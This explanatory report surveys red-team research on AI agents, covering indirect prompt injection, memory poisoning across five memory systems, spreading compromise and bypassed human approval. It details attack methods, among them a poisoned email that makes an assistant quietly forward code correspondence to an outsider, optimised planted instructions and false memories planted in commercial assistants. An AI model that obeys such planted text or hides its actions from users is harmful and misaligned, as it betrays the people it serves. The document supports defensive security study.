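# Memory poisoning, spreading compromise and failed human approval in AI agents: what red teams have found

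## How AI agents are built and where red teams found them weak

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, it can send emails, edit files or make payments, usually with the accounts and permissions of the person it works for. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and some hand parts of a job to other agents.

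Developers and outside researchers test these systems with red teams, which look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's consent or by attacking a test copy. Three failures, all involving parts that a simple chatbot lacks, dominate what red teams reported in 2025 and 2026. In the first, an attacker's false content ends up in an agent's memory and later changes its behaviour. In the second, a compromise spreads from the component where it began to others that nobody attacked directly. In the third, human approval fails to stop a harmful action.

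### One email, followed through an agent

Suppose an assistant handles a project manager's inbox. A supplier emails to ask when a shipment should arrive, and the manager tells the assistant to deal with it.

The assistant starts by calling a tool, a function that the model can request by name and that ordinary software then runs. This one fetches the email, and the software adds it to the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the developer's standing instructions and the manager's request. The model then either answers or calls another tool. After each tool call, the software adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model gives a final answer.

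Next the assistant consults its persistent memory, the information that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. A search finds entries that resemble the current task and adds them to the context too. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant with three memory stores, for facts, past events and procedures. That assistant chose for itself what to save and when to look it up. In our example, the assistant finds a note that the supplier likes delivery dates in writing.

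The date is in a scheduling system that the inbox assistant cannot open, so the assistant messages a second agent, which looks up the shipment and replies. Two or more agents whose outputs affect one another form a multi-agent system, and the agent or program that assigns tasks and collects the results is the orchestrator. The second agent's reply goes into the inbox assistant's context, as the email and the memory entry did.

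Finally, the assistant drafts a reply and asks the manager for permission to send it. This step, in which an agent must get a person's consent before it acts, is called human approval or human-in-the-loop. The manager decides based on what the screen shows, which in some systems is a description the agent wrote.

According to Bryan and colleagues, most agents have some or all of five abilities: acting autonomously, observing their environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. The inbox assistant has all five. By the time it asks for permission, text from at least three sources outside the manager's control has entered its context.

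### Why text that an agent reads can steer it

The difficulty is easier to see by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and a badly written website passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database can never run the input as a command.

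Language models have no equivalent, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's email all arrive in that one sequence, and that the same layers of the network process them. Nothing in the architecture marks some tokens as commands and others as content.

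Developers put labels around each piece of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some labels priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Part of the reason may be how models represent the labels internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. When they ran it on text whose style and label disagreed, it classified the text by style, so text that sounded like a user was classified as a user's even under a tool's label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from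 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. If that result holds widely, an agent can act on an instruction from the wrong source even when everything it reads is correctly labelled.

This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no account on the system. To attack the inbox assistant, they would only need the manager's email address. Microsoft calls this XPIA, short for cross-domain prompt injection. Bryan and colleagues called it potentially the most significant failure in agents, because so many agents consume outside data and because it leads to other failures. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026), after another year of tests, Microsoft's red team still rated it the most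 reliable way to get a first foothold.

David C suggests thinking of the result as a confused deputy, a component with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing that authority. Here, the assistant has access to the manager's files that the supplier lacks. Software engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. But David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use one for the job.

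### Why the damage goes beyond one bad answer

The damage from a chatbot's bad answer usually depends on what the reader does with it. In AI agents, memory, delegation and approval each make the damage depend less on the reader's actions.

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. The content has to pass three stages. The agent must write it to memory, retrieve it in a later session and then use it, that is, act on it. The chance of getting through is a product:

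P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given write) × P(use, given retrieve)

If each of the three stages succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds one time in eight. Failure at any stage stops the attack. In Bryan and colleagues' experiment with the email assistant, the failures came at retrieval, because the agent had not looked in its memory. But the attacker has to get the entry into memory only once, and it can then cause harm in any later session where it is relevant. If the chance of harm in each of these sessions is q, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n sessions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At 5% per session, that passes 60% after twenty sessions. The delay also makes the attack harder to investigate, because the session in which the harm occurs may not contain the malicious email.

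A cascade is the spread of a compromise from the component where it began to others that were not attacked directly. The scheduling agent in the example does not read outside email, but it reads messages from an agent that does. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a graph, with models, tools, memory and people as nodes and their communications as edges. To test an agent, the researchers plant hostile text on an edge and track its effects downstream. They tried this on an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises the results, refines the summary and produces a report.

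In these tests, compromise did not always grow from one step to the next. On a risk scale from 0 to 1, hostile text planted in search results averaged 0.38 at the first summary and 0.17 in the final report, so the later stages filtered much of it out. Attacks that a user typed in directly showed no such decline (0.42 at the start, 0.44 at the end). In one scenario, the hostile text was meant to copy itself from step to step, but it never did in 105 runs. The system was fairly limited, though, with a fixed order of steps and tools that could only search. A compromise has more ways to spread in an agent that chooses its own steps and can write to shared files.

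Human approval should catch whatever the earlier stages let through. Bryan and colleagues say an attacker can bypass it by exploiting either a flaw in the program's logic, so that the check does not work as intended, or a human weakness, so that the person agrees to a malicious action. They expected autonomous agents to ask for approval less often than earlier systems, either only for high-value actions or only once for each kind of action. If an agent asks only once, a mistaken approval covers every later action of that kind and makes the harmful action look authorised in the record.

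### Microsoft's taxonomy, 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public attempt to classify these failures comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, the group that attacks the company's own AI systems. It published its first taxonomy, the paper by Bryan and colleagues, in April 2025. Microsoft's accompanying announcement said the taxonomy was based on failures found by red-teaming its own agents, review by other groups in the company, and interviews with outside developers. To cover systems that did not yet exist, the team used threat modelling, which means working through a design to find where an attacker could strike. A year later the company described this first version as largely forward-looking, which seems fair, since it was informed prediction supported by some early testing.

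The paper sorts 27 failures into security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures, which harm users or society. It also labels each failure "novel", meaning unique to agents, or "existing", meaning already seen in other AI systems but more likely or more harmful in agents.

Memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection and approval bypass were all classed as "existing" because of where they had appeared before, which did not mean they were minor. The announcement singled out memory poisoning as particularly insidious because nothing in a typical agent checked the meaning of what the agent stored.

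The novel security failures mostly need more than one agent. In agent compromise, an attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or replaces its model with one the attacker controls. Agent injection means adding a new malicious agent to the system, which is different from prompt injection. In the paper's hypothetical example, someone adds ten agents to a group that decides by vote, all set to vote the same way. In agent impersonation, a new agent passes for an existing one, for instance by using the same name as the agent that performs security checks. The other three failures are manipulating the order in which agents work, tampering with the process that creates new agents, and assembling a jailbreak (text that makes a model ignore its safety rules) from the outputs of several agents so that no filter checks the complete text.

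Version 2.0 followed in June 2026, after twelve months of tests on deployed systems. The technology had moved in the meantime. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, came out in January 2026, and by Microsoft's account an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, while its marketplace held 336 malicious plugins. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, had become the usual standard for connecting models to tools, and in 2025 the public catalogue of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also gone into everyday use. The update added seven categories:

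- Agentic supply chain compromise: a tampered plugin, prompt template or tool description brings hostile instructions into the agent in plain language, with no malicious code.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect what the agent is working towards, without taking it over completely.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have, and the orchestrator does not check.
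- Visual attacks on computer-use agents: content on the screen that looks harmless to a person carries instructions for the agent.
- Session context contamination: material from early in a long session biases later steps, and no single step sets off a safety control.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the trust built into these protocols, for example with one tool server that overrides the behaviour of another.
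- Capability and architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its memory interfaces or the rules that trigger an approval request.

Several of these extend the three main failures. Session context contamination resembles memory poisoning, but it happens within a single session and needs no memory store. Trust escalation can let a compromise gain authority as it spreads. Disclosure matters to human approval because an attacker who knows which actions trigger an approval request can look for a way around them. Microsoft also wrote that the year of testing had "falsified" some of its earlier predictions, but its announcement does not say which ones, an omission that matters to anyone relying on the 2025 list.

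### OWASP's list beside it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community led by a nonprofit foundation, and many companies use its top-ten lists as a baseline for software security. It published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, according to OWASP (2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10. Six cover goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. The other four directly concern memory, the spread of compromise and human approval.

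| OWASP entry | Nearest Microsoft categories, 2025 | Related additions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning; knowledge base poisoning | Session context contamination |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agent impersonation | Inter-agent trust escalation |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | No single match; agent compromise comes closest | None |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | Human-in-the-loop bypass | None |

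Microsoft's scheme and OWASP's match only loosely in places. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises ASI08 as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows. The fault can be accidental. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a monitoring agent that misreads normal traffic as an attack, after which other agents shut down parts of the network. Microsoft's scheme classifies what went wrong in a component and has no entry for the spread itself. It does count a software flaw that skips the approval request as a bypass, but that flaw fits poorly under OWASP's ASI09, which concerns people who trust an agent too much.

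The two lists do not independently confirm each other. Two members of Microsoft's red team, Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, sat on OWASP's expert review board, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy had drawn on an earlier OWASP document. The evidence behind the entries is also uneven. The launch announcement says the risks are not theoretical, and it cites an attack on Google's Gemini assistant as a case of memory poisoning, but it names no cases for inter-agent messages, cascades or human trust.

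### What an attack success rate can and cannot show

Most red-team studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Each study uses its own definitions of "goal" and "attempt", which can greatly change the rate.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which participants attacked AI agents using indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. But they could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging,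 and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%.

Measured success rates also depend on the judging method. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two methods to the same 14,560 runs of an agent. The rates of complete success were similar, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but when partial compliance was also counted, they were 7.6% and 12.6%.

The number of attempts matters more than either. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had the lowest success rate, 0.5% per attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, in which attacks on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a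 hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that some targets keep resisting while others fall quickly, and the average doesn't show this difference.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same underlying quantity and both measure it validly. They liken the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models in Gray Swan's competition, and were near 100% in an earlier contest reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The models and scenarios had changed between the contests, so by the paper's standard the drop is poor evidence that agents became safer.

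Low attack success rates are especially doubtful when they come from a fixed set of attacks. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human red teams and adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises with knowledge of the defence, came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their research assistant. Of their 22 attack scenarios, 19 succeeded at least once, including some with very low average scores, so a shorter test could easily have passed the system as safe.

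A single successful attack can show that a path to harm exists in a given system, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that none exists. Measuring how often attackers take such paths in ordinary use would require counts of real attacks and of the agents exposed to them. Dziemian and colleagues present their figures as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn, because their participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Gray Swan has continued the contest, with further rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These rounds help keep the tested models current but still do not measure how often real attacks occur. Microsoft's tests came closer to real conditions because the systems were in use, but its 2026 announcement reports the frequency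 of each failure only as "high" or "very high", without the number of systems tested or attempts made.

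## Microsoft's tests of poisoned memory, 2025 and 2026

Bryan and colleagues attacked an email assistant for their 2025 taxonomy and could see the stage at which each unsuccessful attempt failed. That makes the experiment a good introduction to the subject, although it used only ten emails and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Giorgio Severi, who led the experiment according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), later worked on a much larger test of the same kind of attack against five memory systems.

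### One email in 2025

The assistant could answer an incoming email, notify its user about it or ignore it. It had separate stores for semantic memory (facts), episodic memory (past events) and procedural memory. The researchers prepared 30 emails, ten for each action. The ten that called for an answer were all about the company's internal code and APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

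Before any of these emails, the assistant received a poisoned one. It looked like a routine question about documentation, but it also contained an instruction to send later correspondence about code and APIs to an address outside the company. The assistant saved that instruction in semantic memory, alongside genuine facts. When someone later asked about a code project, a memory search could return the instruction as relevant background, and the assistant would then forward the correspondence.

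It did so for four of the ten emails. For the other six, it answered without looking in its memory. Retrieval was the only stage that failed, because the assistant had written the instruction to memory and acted on it each time it retrieved it.

The researchers then changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to require the assistant to search its memory before answering any email. After that, the assistant did so every time, and it forwarded the correspondence in over 80% of cases.

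A developer could easily make the same change for good reasons. An assistant that answers without checking its notes will forget what its user has told it, so more checking makes it better at its job as long as the notes are genuine. But this assistant had no way to tell poisoned notes from genuine ones, and the extra checking retrieved both. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a more general trade-off in which agents that write and retrieve memories aggressively do better on long tasks but also give attackers more openings. Part of the jump in this experiment may be due to the wording of the new prompt, which singled out code infrastructure, the subject of the emails the attacker wanted, as a topic on which checking memory mattered.

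The poisoning had no noticeable effect on how the assistant handled unrelated emails, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. At first the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its answer, which revealed the attack. After the researchers reworded the planted instruction, the assistant answered the sender normally and forwarded the thread separately. In the researchers' printed example, the poisoned email appears to come from a colleague, which favours the attack, but an outsider would have to fake or take over such an address.

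Ten emails are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. For four successes in ten, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 17% to 69%. Bryan and colleagues gave no count for the second round. If it used the same ten emails, "over 80%" means at least nine successes, and the interval for nine runs from about 60% to 98%, which overlaps the first. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat the emails as independent trials when all of them depended on one poisoned email. The diagnosis is better supported than the rates because it is based on what the assistant visibly did in each case.

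By 2026, Microsoft's red team had evidence that the problem went beyond this one assistant. It reported that over a year of tests on deployed systems, it had often seen memory poisoning combined with indirect prompt injection. It did not report whether some kinds of memory were easier to poison than others.

### One instruction, five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *MemoryDojo*. Three of the five authors (Severi, Blake Bullwinkel and Amanda Minnich) also contributed to the 2025 taxonomy, so the paper's results extend that work but do not independently confirm it.

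The researchers joined tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into 155 sequences. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In one sequence, an agent creates a calendar event from some emails, then writes a packing list, then deletes the largest file on a drive. Each task is a separate session with a fresh context. Before a session starts, the memory system searches for entries related to the user's request and adds them to the context. When the session ends, the memory system receives a record of the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and stores whatever it is designed to store.

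To attack the agent, the researchers plant a single instruction, normally in one tool result in the first session. Depending on the domain, the attacker wants the agent to send a certain email, recommend a certain hotel, transfer $10 or send a direct message on Slack. Because the instruction appears only once, it can affect a later session only through the agent's memory.

Four measurements follow the instruction from there:

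- **Insertion** is the share of runs in which memory contains the planted instruction after the first session, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
- **Retrieval** is the share of later tasks for which the memory system hands the agent at least one entry containing it.
- **Task-level reach** is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.
- **Trajectory-level reach** is the share of whole sequences in which the agent does so at least once after the first session.

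Retrieval, on this definition, already takes account of insertion, since memory cannot bring back an instruction that it never stored. That leaves a simple product:

task-level reach = retrieval × P(action, given retrieval)

A-MEM, one of the five memory systems, retrieved the poison in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives 21% of all later tasks. For Graphiti, another of the five, the rates were 33.43% and 23.21%, which gives under 8%. Nearly the whole difference came from how often each system retrieved the poison, since an agent that saw it was about equally likely to act on it with either system.

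The table gives the results for the 93 sequences that stay within one domain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran both the agent and the language-model steps inside each memory system. The same model judged whether an entry contained the poison, so the insertion and retrieval figures depend on its judgement.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Action given retrieval | Task-level reach | Trajectory-level reach |
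|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

Yang and colleagues tested no defences and left them to future work. None of the five systems had a defence against poisoning, so the differences in the table come from how each system ordinarily stores and finds information.

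### Why the systems differed

The two systems that return an agent's original text returned poisoned content most often. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory made of linked notes. Each note keeps the original text of an interaction, along with keywords, tags and a description that a language model writes. In the benchmark, every finished session became one note, and a search returned up to five notes, including some that were only linked to the best matches. A search that matches any part of a note returns the whole note, including any instruction inside a tool result.

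A-MEM's 90% is also partly a result of the short test sequences, which left its memory nearly empty. Most sequences had five or ten sessions, and a search that returns five notes can return everything when the memory holds no more than five. Judging by the benchmark's sequence lengths, the memory was that small in about 58% of the later tasks.

Memora, itself a Microsoft system, is described in *MEMORA* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It stores concise facts under headings that describe their subject, and links each fact to the episode it came from. A search can also return the linked episodes, which gives the agent useful context but means that a harmless fact can bring a poisoned episode with it. In one case that Yang and colleagues traced, a search returned twelve facts and seven linked episodes, and the poison was in an episode linked to a harmless fact.

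Graphiti also keeps the original text, and its insertion rate was as high as the others'. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how it stores each episode in full, then uses a language model to extract entities, such as people and places, and facts that relate one entity to another. In the benchmark, a search returned ten of these facts and none of the original text. An instruction does not fit easily into a relation between two entities, which is probably why it so often disappeared. In one banking run, Yang and colleagues found the poison stored word for word in an episode but missing from the facts that the search returned.

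Graphiti's low figure therefore depends on what the search returns, which a developer could change without thinking about security. Every fact in Graphiti links to its source episode, so a developer who wanted to give the agent more detail might add the source text to the search results. The poison would presumably come back with it.

Mem0 dropped much of the poison earlier, when writing to memory. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model picks out the facts worth keeping from each exchange, compares each fact with similar entries, and decides whether to add it, update or delete an entry, or change nothing. The benchmark used a simpler path that only adds facts, but the extraction step still dropped the planted instruction in about four runs out of ten.

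Once the instruction was in Mem0, the system retrieved it for nearly every later task. Dividing 57% retrieval by 61% insertion gives about 93%, which is approximate because longer sequences count for more in the retrieval figure. Mem0's moderate retrieval rate therefore reflects fairly good filtering at insertion and almost none afterwards. With Mem0, the agent acted on retrieved poison 14% of the time, less often than with the other systems. Perhaps the extraction step had turned some of the instructions into flat statements that gave the agent less reason to act, but the published figures do not show whether this happened.

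Letta's design goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed the idea of layered memory from computer operating systems. A small block of core memory is always in the model's context, while past conversations and an archive stay outside it until the model searches them. In the benchmark, a background process could revise the core memory after each session.

With Letta, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 15% of later tasks and at least once in 17% of sequences. These figures are so close that the successes must have been concentrated in a few sequences, where the agent acted on the poison at almost every task. If each later task had carried an independent 15% risk, the attack would have succeeded at least once in about 65% of sequences, given their lengths. The formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ assumes this independence, so here it would greatly overestimate the share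 of sequences affected. Core memory is a plausible explanation for the concentration, since the agent sees any instruction stored there at every task.

Graphiti shows the opposite pattern. Attacks succeeded in only 8% of tasks, but those tasks were spread over 25% of sequences. Graphiti therefore did worse against attackers who need to succeed only once, for example to make a fraudulent payment, while Letta did worse against those who need to succeed repeatedly, for example to copy every email for months.

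### How one poisoned memory becomes several

An instruction can also spread inside a single agent's memory. Yang and colleagues call it "persistence" when the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, and "propagation" when the poison comes back in an entry that the system created or rewrote later.

Propagation can begin with the agent's own behaviour. If the agent retrieves a planted instruction and sends the attacker's email, the record of that session includes the email, and the memory system stores the record as something the agent did. A later search may then find both the original instruction and a record that seems to set a precedent for following it. The researchers left retrieved memories out of each new record, so the systems were not just saving the same entries again.

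Some memory systems also rewrite existing notes. When A-MEM adds a note, it may revise the descriptions, keywords and tags of related notes based on the new one. This helps keep the memory coherent when the notes are sound, but a poisoned note can also corrupt clean ones.

With A-MEM, 60% of the retrievals that contained poison returned only the original entry, 32% returned the original and at least one later copy, and 8% returned only copies. Memora's figures were similar. With Letta and Mem0, less than 2% returned only copies, though about a fifth returned a copy alongside the original.

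These numbers matter for cleanup because deleting the original poisoned entry would not be enough if the agent had already acted on it and saved the result. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk with procedural memory, where an agent stores a poisoned procedure as a past success and reuses it, which influences the procedures it saves later.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies of an instruction may make it look like an established requirement, so that the agent becomes more likely to follow it. In their results, more copying was correlated with more action. But the agent makes copies partly by following the instruction, so this correlation would appear even if the extra copies had no effect. Testing whether they have one would take an experiment that adds or removes copies while holding everything else constant.

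### Stronger versions of the attack

The researchers also tested planted instructions optimised for each memory system, unlike the untailored ones used in the results so far. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly revised the text, and the researchers chose among the versions by their effect on later tasks in a separate simulated environment.

The share of later tasks that the attack reached rose for all five systems. It rose most for Letta, from 15% to 46%. A-MEM went from 21% to 44%, Mem0 from 8% to 21%, Memora from 20% to 30%, and Graphiti only from 7.8% to 9.3%. With A-MEM, the attack now succeeded at least once in 71% of sequences.

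Letta's increase came mainly from the agent's chance of acting on what it retrieved, which rose from 24% to 64%, while retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%. In A-MEM, retrieval was nearly flat and the chance of acting on retrieved content doubled. In Mem0, the extraction step kept the poison in 77% of runs, up from 61%, and the agent acted on it about twice as often. For most of these systems, then, the agent's response to what it read had limited the attack more than memory had, and better wording removed much of that limit.

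The usual test for prompt injection would have missed this, because it measures attack success only in the session in which the agent first reads the instruction. By that measure, optimisation made the attack weaker against three of the systems. With A-MEM, immediate success fell from 25% to 19% while success in later tasks doubled. With Mem0, immediate success fell from 21% to 10% while later success nearly tripled.

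Unlike the attack on the 2025 email assistant, the optimised attack sometimes disrupted legitimate work so much that users might well notice, even if they did not guess the reason. Agents using Letta completed 69% of their legitimate tasks under the plain attack and 54% under the optimised one. With A-MEM, completion fell from 72% to 61%. It hardly changed with Graphiti and rose with Memora.

The researchers reused the optimised texts against three other models, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Graphiti had the lowest task-level reach with every model, between 0.3% and 9%. A-MEM stayed between 24% and 44%, and Memora between 30% and 49%. Letta's results varied much more. With GLM-5.3 Flash, it retrieved the poison for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them.

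GPT-5.4 mini's results were the clearest sign that immediate and delayed attacks are different problems. With Mem0, the model followed the planted instruction 65% of the time in the first session but in only 2% of later tasks. With Memora, it followed the instruction in 49% of later tasks. The researchers changed the agent's model and the memory system's model together, so these comparisons cannot show which one was responsible.

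### The effect of a long benign history

Sequences that begin with an empty memory are easier to attack, as the A-MEM figures suggested. Yang and colleagues made the test harder in three steps.

The researchers first planted the optimised instruction halfway through a sequence, when the agent already had other memories. Task-level reach fell from 46% to 7% with Letta, from 44% to 32% with A-MEM and from 30% to 23% with Memora, but rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0.

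The researchers next mixed tasks from all four domains in 31 longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, and ran each sequence once for each of the four attack goals. The agent followed the planted instruction mostly during tasks in the domain it was written for. With Letta, it followed the instruction in 38% of those tasks and 6% of the others. With every system except Graphiti, an instruction meant for one domain sometimes took effect in another. For example, a planted banking instruction could lead to a payment during a task unrelated to banking.

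In these longer runs, reach declined with four of the systems as the agent completed more tasks after the attack. With Letta, it stayed at around 15% even more than 30 tasks later, as one would expect if the instruction was stored in core memory.

Finally, the researchers filled the memory with ordinary conversation before the attack. They replayed an average of 48 sessions between a user and an assistant, about 500 messages in all, and then ran the same mixed sequences.

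| Memory system | Retrieval, memory empty at start | Retrieval, after benign history | Task-level reach, memory empty at start | Task-level reach, after benign history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The systems still stored the poison about as often as before. For A-MEM and Memora, the agent was also just as likely to act on poison it retrieved, at around 12%. But the poison was retrieved less often, because a search returns a limited number of entries and the planted instruction now competed with dozens of older sessions.

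The lower rates per task can understate the risk over a long run. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences, because a small chance at each task adds up. The poison also made agents using A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 worse at answering questions about the benign conversations.

Competition in the search cannot fully explain why the attack's success rate against Letta fell to zero. Letta still retrieved the poison in 8% of later tasks (roughly 200 of about 2,600), but the agent never acted on it. At the earlier rate, it would be expected to do so about 50 times. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to core memory and how it summarised new material, so that the instruction mostly did not become established in core memory. That would fit the earlier results, in which successful attacks on Letta seemed to depend on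 core memory, but they did not test this explanation directly.

Letta may still be vulnerable once it has a history, even though the attack succeeded in none of the 124 runs. The Wilson interval for that result extends to a success rate of about 3%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs reused 31 task sequences and all the planted instructions came from one optimisation method. The histories were also general conversation, such as requests for documentary recommendations. A working assistant's memory would contain more material resembling its current tasks, which might crowd out the planted instructions further or make them easier to find.

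In these runs, the benign history came before the attack. *MemPoison* (2026) reports a test of a different attack, designed to survive memory maintenance, with 10 to 40 rounds of benign dialogue added after the poison. The attack's success rate stayed high when the memory system merged entries, updated them or discarded old ones. Merging did more harm to the agent than to the attack, lowering the agent's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81 as summaries lost or distorted details. A well-used memory may therefore make a new malicious instruction less likely to work but do little to remove one already in memory.

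## False memories planted in commercial assistants

The systems in MemoryDojo were memory components that developers build into their own agents. Most people encounter AI memory in finished products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which save facts about their users and use them in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stranger could plant a false fact in that kind of memory. The attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a report or a web page. The attacker cannot see the user's memories, does not know how the assistant searches them, and takes no part in later conversations.

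The attacker plants a false statement about the user, for example that they prefer a certain brand, have a certain illness or want a liability clause left out of every job offer. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the statement may do nothing until a later request makes it relevant. Such a statement is probably harder to recognise than a planted order to send money or email, because an assistant is supposed to act on its user's preferences and a false preference looks like a real one.

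### Getting the false fact stored

The researchers created 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails, computer code and company filings. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change how the assistant talks to its user, by promoting or smearing a product, attributing a political belief to the user, or inventing a personal detail such as a debt. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for instance by making it send data to an outsider or sabotage its own work.

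An automated search produced the text that carried the false memory into the document. The same text worked with any document and any false memory, so an attacker would not have to write new text for each target.

The tests covered six models and two ways of writing memory. In one, the assistant decides what to save and calls a memory tool, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate model called a manager reads the conversation afterwards and picks out facts to keep, as Mem0 does. This manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, never the document, so the false fact had to appear in the reply before the manager could select it.

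The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the saved memory matched the attacker's meaning, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Change conversation, assistant writes memory | Change conversation, manager writes memory | Change agent's actions, assistant writes memory | Change agent's actions, manager writes memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
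| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek's 96.2% is uncertain because an appendix gives 82.2% for the same test. Every model stored false memories less often with a separate manager, and false memories about an agent's actions were usually harder to plant than false preferences or beliefs.

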